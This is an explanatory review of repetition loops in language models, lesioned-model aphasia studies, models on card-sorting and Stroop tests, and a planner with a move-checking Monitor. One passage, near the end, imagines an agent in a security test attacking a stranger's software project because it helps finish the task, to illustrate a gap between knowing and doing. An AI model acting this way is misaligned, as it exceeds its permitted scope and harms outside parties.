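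As an invented example, suppose a model has just written a phrase and will repeat it with a fixed probability of 0.95. It will repeat the phrase 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19 more times on average, but the loop will always end eventually. Now suppose the probability of repeating starts at 0.5, and each repeat halves the chance of stopping, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on. The model moves on immediately half the time, but in about 29 percent of cases it never stops repeating the phrase.

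Lowering the temperature also prolongs repetition. If the model can only repeat the phrase or move on, a 0.95 probability of repeating it means odds of 19 to 1. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds to 361 to 1, so the model repeats the phrase an average of 361 more times before moving on, up from 19. At a temperature of zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so it never stops repeating the phrase.

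Researchers have known about loops since the early days of large language models. Pipis and colleagues trace the wider interest to Ari Holtzman and colleagues, whose 2019 work on "neural text degeneration" showed that always favouring the most probable text produces bland, repetitive output. Other researchers soon tried penalising tokens that had already appeared, and "unlikelihood training", which trains a model to assign lower probability to repeated text. By 2022 several groups had also reported that a model's confidence grows as it repeats itself. Loops then became less common as models grew and their training text improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

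### Copying from earlier text

Most language models are transformers, networks built from two main kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from some earlier tokens to the current position. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately.

Copying is a normal part of how language models work. Some attention heads, called induction heads, specialise in continuing earlier patterns. An induction head finds where the current token appeared before and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. If a letter mentions "Dr Okafor" and the model later writes "Dr", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that these heads appear abruptly early in training, and that removing them destroys most of a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

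Copying can also keep a loop going. After one repeat, the text contains an example of the phrase following itself, and each further repeat adds another. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads outweigh the other heads in determining the output. It also reports that *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) found two mechanisms that sustain repetition. One is a specialised copying circuit that develops late in training and makes confident predictions. Two loops that look identical may therefore have different causes, as two perseverative errors can.

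Other researchers look for the cause of repetition in the training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, and produced less when the experimenters hid some of the repeated words from the attention heads during training. This is compatible with an explanation based on copying circuits, because the text shapes the circuits. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of words recur in the training text and how reliably the second word follows the first.

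Copying from a prompt superficially resembles echolalia, but the two differ in their triggers, content and function.

| | Echolalia | Copying by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another person's words, heard just now or earlier | Earlier text that matches the current text, whoever wrote it |
| Content | Words or whole sentences, sometimes with a changed pronoun | Whatever followed the match, such as a name, a number or a sentence |
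| Purpose | Sometimes none, sometimes to gain time or communicate | Better prediction of the next token, which often helps with the task |

The difference in trigger matters most because it separates echolalia from palilalia, the repetition of one's own words. A model receives the user's words and its own as one sequence of tokens. Markers show who wrote what, but an induction head can continue a pattern from either source, so the same mechanism can produce something like echolalia or palilalia.

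Severe echolalia is usually explained as the result of a repetition system that is no longer inhibited. This is roughly parallel to the theory that language models repeat text because induction heads dominate the output. Both explanations have the same weakness, since a word may be copied either because copying is too strong or because the alternatives are too weak.

### Loops in reasoning models

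Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as a loop if the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 percent of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37 percent.

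Some of these models were "students", small models trained on text from a larger "teacher". One student looped in 30 percent of its responses, while its teacher looped in only 4 percent. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. The same student also looped more often on harder problems, in 51 percent of attempts at the hardest and 13 percent at the easiest.

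In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits or analysing a logical paradox. They distinguished loops of digits from loops of statements.

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
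| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning on) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (reasoning on) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Every kind of model produced digit loops, but statement loops came mostly from open reasoning models. The tasks were meant to provoke loops, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. On AIME problems, no model looped in more than 10 percent of its responses. The models in the table are also at least a year old. Still, in November 2026 *Jais 3* added a training stage against loops for all six of its models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

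Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's size and its tendency to loop, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. In the data from Duan's team, the looping rate in one model family fell from 62 to 56 to 50 percent as the models grew from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, but in another family it stayed at about 30 percent. The two teams also used different tasks and temperatures.

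Loop rates also depend on how loops are defined. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that 46 percent of one model's answers contained some repeated sequence of eight items, but only 4 to 6 percent met a stricter test for loops or repeated whole sentences.

### What starts a loop

Growing confidence explains why a loop continues, but not why it begins. Pipis and colleagues studied how loops begin by training a small transformer to navigate a simple maze. One path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the next move from the junction was the correct branch with probability 0.7 and a return to the start with probability 0.3.

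Going back is easy to learn because the start is always marked. Choosing the correct branch is hard, and a model that can't tell the five branches apart will divide the 0.7 probability of moving forward equally among them. Each branch then gets 0.14, which makes going back, at 0.3, the most probable single move. With greedy decoding, such a model returns to the start every time, although its training examples usually moved forward. The transformer behaved much like this, reaching the goal in only 5.5 percent of mazes, compared with the 20 percent expected from picking a branch at random.

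A second experiment removed this difficulty by using training examples in which a branch was picked at random and a wrong pick led back to the junction for another try. The transformer learned probabilities close to 0.2 for each branch, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. On 80 percent of consecutive visits to the junction, it gave the highest probability to the same branch as before. With greedy decoding, it therefore kept trying the same few branches and reached the goal in 44 percent of mazes.

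The model's repetition can't be explained entirely by copying its earlier choice, because its second-ranked option, which it never chose, also stayed the same on 60 percent of visits.

A maze is far simpler than a mathematics problem, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that other causes probably contribute. But they found signs of the first mechanism in the letter puzzle. The teacher made good progress when it took over just before the student's final loop began, so the student seems to have lacked a strong enough next step.

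### Reconsidering the same step

A model can repeat the same reasoning without repeating itself word for word. In another problem from Pipis and colleagues, a model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started again.

Both kinds of repetition can occur in one response. In the cases Duan and colleagues analysed, sentences first repeated the same meaning in different words, then repeated verbatim. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which often introduce a new attempt, were unusually frequent just before the loop. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes models that were meant to review stories but kept rewriting short, sensible pieces of the review. Such loops occurred in 3,551 of 4,007 failed reviews.

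More often, a model reconsiders for a while and then finishes. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined what answer five reasoning models would have given at each step, and found that between 41 and 52 percent of their reasoning tokens came after they had first reached their final answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) separates rethinking, where a model changes its approach, from rechecking, where it verifies a result it already has, and finds that many rechecks are repeated and trivial. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites an analysis in which such checks rarely caught an error.

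An extra check is not necessarily a fault, since the answer might fail it. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme cases as failures of control, in which a model fails to detect that it already has the correct answer. These models do plenty of checking but lack a reliable way to use the results to stop or change course.

### Breaking a loop

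Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy for loops, but it lets a model escape by chance without making the correct step more probable. It made most loops disappear in Pipis and colleagues' tests, but the students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. In a version of the hard maze that included some exploration, the transformer averaged 67 steps at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

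Repetition penalties lower the score of tokens that have already appeared, including tokens that the text needs to repeat. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) gives the example of a model that, under a strong penalty, changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a more selective method called DRY, which lowers a token's score only if the token would extend a sequence that occurs earlier in the text.

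Training can address the cause more directly. In the second maze, Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples to favour untried branches. The transformer then stopped revisiting branches and reached the goal every time, even with greedy decoding.

Results with full-sized models are more mixed. *One Byte, One Token* describes a model trained to prefer clean answers to repetitive ones. Combined with an earlier training stage, this preference training cut the share of bad samples (those that repeated, stuttered or ran to the length limit) from 11.9 to 0.2 percent. But preference training also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 97.7 to 80.7 percent, and adding the earlier stage raised it only to 92.7 percent.

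Loop detectors leave the model as it is and watch it work. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the internal activity that accompanies statement loops. It gives each sentence i a score xᵢ, and the detector keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal text, so the total grows only when scores stay above normal. The detector raises an alarm if the total remains high for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64 to 76 percent of loops before the verbatim repetition began, with an average lead of at least 1,300 tokens. It also raised false alarms in 24 to 34 percent of normal responses.

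If the detector raises false alarms in 28 percent of normal responses, most of its alarms will be wrong when loops are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses will loop and the detector catches 74 percent of them. It will catch 37 loops and interrupt 266 normal responses, so only about one alarm in eight will be correct. The false-alarm rate could be lower on easier tasks than the ones Duan and colleagues used.

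*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only after a loop has begun. It checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high redundancy and unusual confidence. If these signs persist, it deletes the repeated passage from the stored record of earlier tokens that the attention heads use. On prompts meant to cause loops, two small models looped in 93.5 to 100 percent of runs without LoopGuard and in 1.3 to 2.7 percent with it.

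Timing was important, since deleting parts of the record throughout, without waiting for signs of a loop, still left a loop rate of 80 percent. But the results may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers defined a loop partly by the same low variety and redundancy that the detector responds to. They acknowledge that the detector may miss repetition in different words.

### Lesioned models and aphasic speech

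The models discussed so far were undamaged, so their loops do not closely parallel symptoms that follow a stroke. Lesioning a model, which means deleting or disturbing some of its weights to see which behaviours fail, allows a more direct comparison.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, lesioned five models of about 1 billion parameters each by zeroing between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer at a time. The damaged models then described a scene, repeated words and sentences, and answered questions such as "Do you cut grass with an axe?"

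Another language model scored 112,426 of their outputs for symptoms from a text-based aphasia test. It scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, in the same way. Of these, 5,000 came from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

| Symptom | Model outputs | Human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loops | 43.4% | 10.9% |
| Off-topic replies | 39.4% | 31.6% |
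| Unclear meaning | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| Trouble finding words | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Empty speech | 0.2% | 14.1% |

The symptoms also combined differently in the human and model samples. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language specialists scored by hand, 50 of the 306 human samples fitted the pattern of a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model samples did. In the human samples, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three in the model samples.

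The high rate of loops is the least reliable part of this comparison, because Roll and colleagues used greedy decoding without a repetition penalty, which inflates loops. In one model, loops after damage to a feed-forward component disappeared when they raised the temperature to 0.7 and added a penalty. They also report a combined score for loops, stock phrases and off-topic replies in longer texts. It averaged 33.4 percent for lesioned models and 32.3 percent for intact ones, so the lesions added almost nothing to it. People telling stories averaged 14.2 percent.

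The low rates of unclear meaning and word-finding trouble are harder to attribute to greedy decoding. They may partly reflect the difference between speech and writing, because a model trained mostly on written text is unlikely to produce the hesitations found in speech transcripts. The scoring is also uncertain. When the researchers tried other language models as scorers, one model's scores for individual symptoms matched the original scores fairly well, but another's hardly matched at all.

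Damage to attention components and damage to feed-forward components produced different patterns of symptoms, with feed-forward damage leading more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text. But the difference was small. Given the symptoms of a single lesion, a classifier correctly identified which kind of component was damaged only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

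Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a closer match with aphasia in *Bridging Brains and Models*. They used a model whose layers each contain 64 small subnetworks called experts, and damaged the experts that mattered most for grammar or for meaning. They concluded that the results closely resembled Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, respectively. Retraining the undamaged experts restored some of the lost ability.

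In a follow-up, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on the speech of people with each type of aphasia to find the components most involved in producing it. Damage to these components lowered scores on a standard aphasia test in a more systematic, aphasia-like way than random damage of the same size.

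These findings can all be correct. The two studies by Wang's group show that carefully chosen damage can push a model towards a particular type of aphasia. This result is weaker than it sounds, because damaging the parts that matter most for grammar should harm grammar in almost any system. Roll and colleagues instead damaged every kind of component and tested whether the overall symptoms resembled those of patients.

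A search for the best matches also found some resemblance. Damage to one attention component produced a symptom profile with a similarity of 0.81 to that of people with anomic aphasia, whose main problem is finding words. A similarity of 1 would mean the same proportions of symptoms. But the same profile had a similarity of 0.70 to that of people without aphasia, so much of the match was not specific to aphasia.

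### Which kind of perseveration a loop resembles

Roll and colleagues warn against treating a loop as clinical perseveration. The comparison can still be useful if it separates what a loop looks like from what causes it.

A verbatim loop runs without a break, so it looks more like continuous perseveration or palilalia than recurrent perseveration, in which the old response returns after a gap. But continuous perseveration is usually explained as a fault in motor output, which can't be the cause in a language model.

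The causes are closer to those proposed for recurrent perseveration. Cohen and Dehaene thought that an old word can replace a new one because the new one is too weak, and the same thing happens in a transformer in the hard maze. The rival explanation, that the old word is too strong, fits loops that are already under way. One clear difference is that each repeat in a looping model makes the next more likely, whereas people usually become less likely to return to an old word as they name more pictures.

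Cycles of reconsideration look more like stuck-in-set perseveration. The model that kept misapplying the rule for 11 resembles a patient who keeps sorting by colour. Both continued despite a sign of error, which for the model was a contradiction. But unlike the patient's rule, which used to work, the model's approach had never worked. The model may not have had a better one, in which case a monitor that stopped it would not have supplied the missing step.

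Cueing helped the retired mechanic LS name pictures, and it could also help tell these possibilities apart. For a looping model, the cue would be the first few words of the correct next step. If the model then finished the problem, its main difficulty was finding that step. If it went back to the loop, the influence of the repeated text was probably too strong.

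## Language models on tests of executive function

Some researchers have given language models the tests that clinicians use with patients, mainly card sorting and the Stroop test. Some models scored like people with a serious impairment, and others scored as well as healthy adults. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The reasons the results differ still matter, because they affect any attempt to use a clinical test on a machine.

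### Card sorting

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), de Langis, Park and colleagues described each card in words, such as "two red triangles", and presented 102 cards in one conversation. The rule changed every 10 to 15 cards. They tested six text models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, and two Qwen models that accept images. One prompt followed the vague instructions that people receive. Another named the possible rules and told the model to keep the rule after "correct" and try a different one after "incorrect". A third set out similar advice under headings.

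The models sorted between 12 and 52 percent of the cards correctly, compared with about 77 percent for healthy adults. With the vague prompt, six of the eight models scored between 30 and 34 percent, which is what a model would score by picking one of the three rules at random for each card.

Only 0 to 10 percent of the models' responses were perseverative errors, compared with 12 percent for healthy adults. This doesn't show that the models were flexible, because a person has to learn a rule before getting stuck on it, and the models hardly ever learned one.

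*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reported very different results. Perseverative errors made up 31 to 50 percent of the responses from the same six text models. For the smaller Qwen2 model, 50 percent of responses were perseverative errors and 6 percent were other errors, compared with 8 and 62 percent in the later paper with the vague prompt. A clinician might conclude from the earlier figures that the model was stuck on old rules, and from the later ones that it never found a rule.

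The models were the same, so the prompts or the scoring probably explain the change. Even random choices would follow the previous rule at least a fifth of the time. The later paper may therefore have counted an error as perseverative only if the model had first learned the old rule.

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave three commercial models 64 cards, as pictures or as text, and changed the rule after ten correct answers in a row. The models either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows the average number of rules completed, with perseverative errors in brackets.

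| Model | Direct, pictures | Direct, text | Reasoning, pictures | Reasoning, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 (6.2) | 0.3 (11.6) | 2.5 (7.6) | 4.6 (7.6) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 (1.7) | 0.4 (10.1) | 2.9 (7.4) | 4.8 (6.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 (3.1) | 0.5 (15.9) | 4.8 (7.2) | 5.0 (6.3) |

Thirty healthy people averaged 4.7 completed rules and about 6.9 perseverative errors. Five rules is close to the maximum, because completing six would take 60 correct answers and leave room for only four errors.

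The models with the fewest perseverative errors in the table failed almost completely. Gemini made only 1.7 when it answered directly from pictures, because it was hardly following any rule. A model that completes five rules will usually make at least four or five perseverative errors, since the only sign that a rule has changed is a wrong answer. So the number of perseverative errors is hard to interpret without the number of rules completed.

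### Losing a rule and returning to a rejected one

A third study, by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), separates two ways of failing. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, they tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the prompt, they listed the attributes on the cards, warned that the rule could change, and told the models to keep a rule until it failed. The rule changed after five correct answers in a row. A model that needed g cards to complete a rule scored 5/g for that rule, and it scored zero for any rule it did not complete. Its final score was the average over all the rules.

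The easy version had six rules to complete. A model that guessed the first rule immediately and made one error after each change would score (1 + 5 × 5/6) / 6, or about 0.86.

The researchers also measured how often a model returned to a rule that feedback had already ruled out, and how often it made an error after showing, with three correct answers in a row, that it had found the rule. The second kind of error resembles that of Stuss and colleagues' patients who lost a rule they had been following correctly. These are some of the results for the easy version.

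| Model | Cards | Score | Returned to a rejected rule | Lost a rule it had found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Text | 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | Pictures | 0.82 | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Text | 0.84 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Pictures | 0.11 | 32.4% | 33.9% |
| o4-mini | Text | 0.79 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| o4-mini | Pictures | 0.35 | 9.2% | 32.0% |
| GLM 4.6V | Text | 0.30 | 11.5% | 30.5% |
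| GLM 4.6V | Pictures | 0.19 | 44.2% | 8.9% |

Eleven people who could see their earlier choices, as the models could, averaged 0.86 with both text and pictures.

When the test used pictures, o4-mini's errors were mostly losing track of rules it had found, while GLM 4.6V's were mostly going back to rejected rules. This is weak evidence of a double dissociation, although the same pattern in two patients would look like one. GLM 4.6V completed only 1.3 of the six rules on average, so it had few chances to lose track of one, and each model took the test only three times.

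A model can also return to a rejected rule without being stuck. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth possible rule, another model, GLM 4.5V, returned to rejected rules on 68 percent of text cards, up from 2 percent, yet it never lost a rule it had found. It may have failed to consider background colour, which would leave it only rejected rules to try once feedback had ruled out the other three.

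### Why the card-sorting results disagree

The studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. When Hao and colleagues made their models answer directly, the models failed, as most of de Langis and colleagues' models did. The high scores came after the models wrote out their reasoning. Doing so raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from half a rule to five with the same text cards, so at least in that model, the low score did not reflect a fixed inability to switch rules.

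Reasoning did not help every model. In the tests by de Langis and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, reached 53 percent at best, and a reasoning version of Llama did no better than the ordinary one. These reasoning models often hit the 30,000-token limit before reaching an answer. Small models may need more than extra tokens for reasoning.

Layout also affected scores. The strategy advice raised the larger Gemma model's score from 31 to 41 percent, but similar advice under headings lowered it to 20 percent. The larger Qwen2 model did best with the headings, at 52 percent. Instructions can also affect a patient's score, but it would be surprising if headings alone halved it.

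In three of the printed prompt templates, an example meant to illustrate sorting by number matches "two yellow triangles" with "four green triangles", which is sorting by shape. The paper does not make clear whether the models received these versions. If they did, the faulty example may have caused some of their errors.

The length of the conversation is another possible cause. Accuracy fell as the test went on in all six text models, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.51. A person can fail by forgetting the feedback on the last few cards. A model receives the whole conversation again each time, so it can instead fail to find the relevant feedback among all the old feedback.

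Grok 4.1 Fast did almost as well as people when the cards were text but failed when they were pictures, although the rules were the same. Its low score with pictures more likely reflects trouble reading them than inflexibility.

### Long Stroop lists

An advantage of the Stroop test is that researchers can check whether a model sees the colours. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) reported in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that models failed the test as the list of words grew longer. A version of the paper was published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026. The journal's summary, *AI fails classic attention test*, gives figures for two models that had to name the ink colours of conflicting words in a single picture.

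| Words in the list | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | High |
| 10 | 57% | High |
| 20 | Not given | High |
| 40 | 15% | 24% |

The summary reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. When lists mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell almost to zero. Dolan's (2026) interview with Patel, in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower figures: 1 percent for GPT-4o at both 20 and 40 words, and 10 percent for Claude at 40. These may come from the mixed lists.

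Accuracy near zero is more revealing than accuracy near chance, because a model that had lost track of the colours and was guessing would sometimes be right, while one that read every conflicting word would always be wrong. Patel's team saw the models abandon the instruction and read the words. The models also named the colours of strings of Xs almost perfectly. They could evidently find each item and identify its colour, so neither poor colour vision nor the length of the list can explain the failure without the presence of the words.

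Mixed lists may have been harder because reading a word that matches its ink color gives the right answer. When a model answers "red" for the word "red" in red ink, that answer is consistent with both naming the ink color and reading the word, and the model predicts its next answer partly from it.

Patel argues that transformers lack a way for a goal to take priority from the outset and hold back the stronger response. In his view, their attention mechanism can only apply a "soft constraint", whereas human executive control applies a hard one. The results show that the instruction had too little influence on these models, but not that a soft constraint is the wrong kind, since human control is also a soft constraint on Miller and Cohen's account.

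When the models wrote computer code to identify the colours, they tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel regards both this and step-by-step reasoning as ways of avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision so that they can't read the words. This objection is fair if the aim is to measure suppression, but it matters less to someone who only needs the right colours. The same applies to patients who get through the Hayling test by naming things in the room.

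### What a clinical test measures in a model

A model may have read many descriptions of the card-sorting test during training. To check whether this explained their results, Hao and colleagues replaced the cards with alien planetary systems, using orbits in place of shapes, atmospheres in place of colours, and moons in place of the number of figures. The models again failed when they answered directly and did well when they reasoned, so memorised facts about coloured shapes can't explain the high scores. The models might still have recognised the structure of the puzzle, but flexible people also apply known strategies to unfamiliar material.

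In de Langis and colleagues' version of the flanker task, a model saw a row of letters and had to respond to the middle one. When the surrounding letters called for a different response, models that answered directly were right about 40 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 96 percent for people. Letting a Llama model reason first raised its accuracy on these rows from 47 to 91 percent.

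This looks like a failure to ignore the surrounding letters, but the model may not have known which letter was in the middle, a possibility the researchers raised in their earlier paper. Rows in which all the letters call for the same response don't rule this out, because a model can answer correctly without finding the middle letter. Rows in which the surrounding letters call for no response would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy stayed low on those rows, the difficulty would be in finding the middle letter.

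A test of flexibility should also predict flexibility elsewhere. Haznitrama and colleagues compared scores on their harder text version of card sorting with performance on a test in which the task changes partway through a conversation. The correlation across the ten models was only 0.24 and not statistically significant. Average scores on their whole set of tests, which also covered reasoning and spatial memory, correlated at 0.86 with average scores on general AI benchmarks. Ten models are too few to be sure, but the tests may mostly measure general capability. Card-sorting scores in people, similarly, partly reflect fluid intelligence.

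Haznitrama and colleagues point out that a clinical test is standardised on a particular population and needs new validation before use on another. From decades of work with patients, clinicians know what tends to accompany a low score. Nobody has comparable evidence for language models, so scoring like a patient is not enough to show that a model is "impaired".

Normal scores should be interpreted with the same caution. Roughly the same versions of the card-sorting and spatial memory tests were difficult for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as for people, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. For the other eight models, the correlations were near zero or negative. A shared pattern of difficulty is better evidence that models and people use similar mechanisms than a similar total score is, but different mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

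Hao and colleagues also asked their models to role-play people with particular impairments, and the models made errors like those of patients. They took this as a hint that the models may switch rules in a way similar to the brain. The result is equally a reason for caution, because if an instruction is enough to make an undamaged model reproduce a patient's pattern of errors, we can't identify the mechanism from the pattern alone.

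A model that predicts people's choices accurately may not behave as people do. Suppose a person chooses option A 50 times and then option B 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same program makes the choices itself, starting with A, it will never switch to B.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained further on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. They had it make its own choices in a task where the better of two options changed halfway through, and in some runs it never switched. On card sorting, which was not part of its extra training, it made many more perseverative errors than people and lost the correct rule more often.

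### Stating the right answer and acting against it

Some models can describe a task correctly and still do it badly. When Patel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, with no instructions, it identified the Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but got three of the ten colours wrong. A reasoning model tested by de Langis and colleagues wrote that its last answer had been correct and then considered changing the rule, although the prompt had told it to keep a rule that worked.

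Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this knowing-doing gap directly in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model choose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts, like a row of slot machines. A good strategy balances using the machine that has paid best so far against trying machines that might pay more. The model had learned a standard rule for this, which adds a bonus to each machine's average payout, with larger bonuses for machines tried less often, and picks the machine with the highest total.

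The model worked out the rule's answer correctly 87 percent of the time. Of those times, it chose the machine the rule called for in only 21 percent, and in 58 percent it chose whichever machine looked best among those it had already tried. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded good choices, narrowed the gap between its calculations and its choices.

The model wrote the right answer just before making the wrong choice, so missing knowledge can't explain the error. The written calculation may have influenced the choice less than the record of past payouts, which was also in the prompt. If so, the two influences competed within one network, and the additional training could have changed their balance without adding a separate controller.

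The same gap would matter more in an agent that can do damage. Suppose an agent running a security test attacks a stranger's software project because that helps it finish the test. When someone asks it about such an attack in a separate conversation, it answers that the attack would be harmful.

Luria's patient Zav. could repeat the instruction "Shake hands 3 times" during the task itself and then go on shaking. The imagined agent differs from her because it gives its judgement in answer to a separate question. Its answer shows that it can recognise the harm, but not that this judgement plays any part while it is attacking. The slot-machine experiment is closer to Zav.'s case in this respect, since the model wrote the correct answer immediately before acting against it.

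The failures also differ in that Zav. could not carry out a simple plan, while the agent carries out a complicated one in which the attack serves its task. The agent may neglect the harm, as Duncan's participants neglected the plus and minus signs, or it may register the harm and give the task more weight. In the second case, its ability to follow a goal is intact, and the problem is which goal it follows.

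Asking the agent to judge the harm just before it attacks, within the same task, would help distinguish these explanations. If the question alone made it stop, neglect would be the better explanation, since similar prompting helped some of Duncan's participants. If it answered that the attack was harmful and went ahead anyway, a reminder would not be enough to stop it.

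## Adding a critic or a monitor to a generator

A language model can recognise that a step is impossible and still include it in a plan. In 2023 Ida Momennejad and colleagues described a set of connected rooms to several models and asked for routes through them. The models often planned to walk directly between rooms that had no door between them, yet identified the same steps as impossible when asked about them separately. One remedy is to ask whether each step is possible before taking it, and to act on the answer. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad built a system that does this (*Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, 2023).

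### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

The Modular Agentic Planner has six modules, each a separate call to the language model GPT-4 with its own instructions and up to three examples. Mondal and colleagues, who built the planner, compare five of the modules with parts of the prefrontal cortex.

| Module | Receives | Returns | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | The current state and the final goal | An intermediate goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
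| Actor | The current state, the current goal and any feedback from the Monitor | Possible moves | No region named |
| Monitor | The proposed moves | A verdict on whether each is allowed, with feedback if not | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | The current state and a proposed move | The state that would follow | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | A predicted state and the goal | An estimate of the steps still needed | Orbitofrontal cortex |
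| Orchestrator | The current state and the current goal | Whether the goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

One of the tests was a written version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. Numbers replace the discs, and lists A, B and C replace the pegs. Only the last number in a list can move, and it can only move to a list whose numbers are all smaller. The goal is to make list C read 0, 1, 2.

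Suppose A holds 0 and 1, and 2 has already moved to C. The TaskDecomposer might set an intermediate goal of moving 1 and 2 to B, which frees 0 to move. If the Actor proposes moving 1 to C, the Monitor rejects the move because 1 is smaller than 2, and the Actor then proposes B. Once the Actor has two allowed moves, the Predictor predicts the result of each. The system repeats this one move further ahead, the Evaluator scores the outcomes, and the system takes the first move on the best path.

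The table shows the results for problems with three numbers, including versions of the planner with one part removed.

| Method | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with two worked examples | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-4 with examples that spell out each step | 42% | 22% |
| Several copies of GPT-4 in a debate | 25% | 24% |
| Full planner | 74% | 0% |
| Planner without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
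| Planner without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
| Planner without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

The planner solved 24 percent of the four-number problems, while the other methods solved at most 5 percent. It did worse than GPT-4 with worked examples on a route-finding task where the rewards changed partway through, averaging 48 percent to GPT-4's 54 percent. It also needed about 43 calls to GPT-4 for each three-number problem. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the comparison between versions of the planner is more useful than the scores.

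Mondal and colleagues conclude that the Monitor was the most important part. Without it, the planner made illegal moves about as often as GPT-4 alone and solved fewer problems than GPT-4 with two worked examples. But a problem counted as solved only if the plan contained no illegal moves, so removing the part that blocks them was bound to lower the score. Removing the ability to look ahead lowered the score almost as much. The planner solved 27 percent of the problems without the Monitor and 32 percent without look-ahead, a difference of about one problem in the set of 24.

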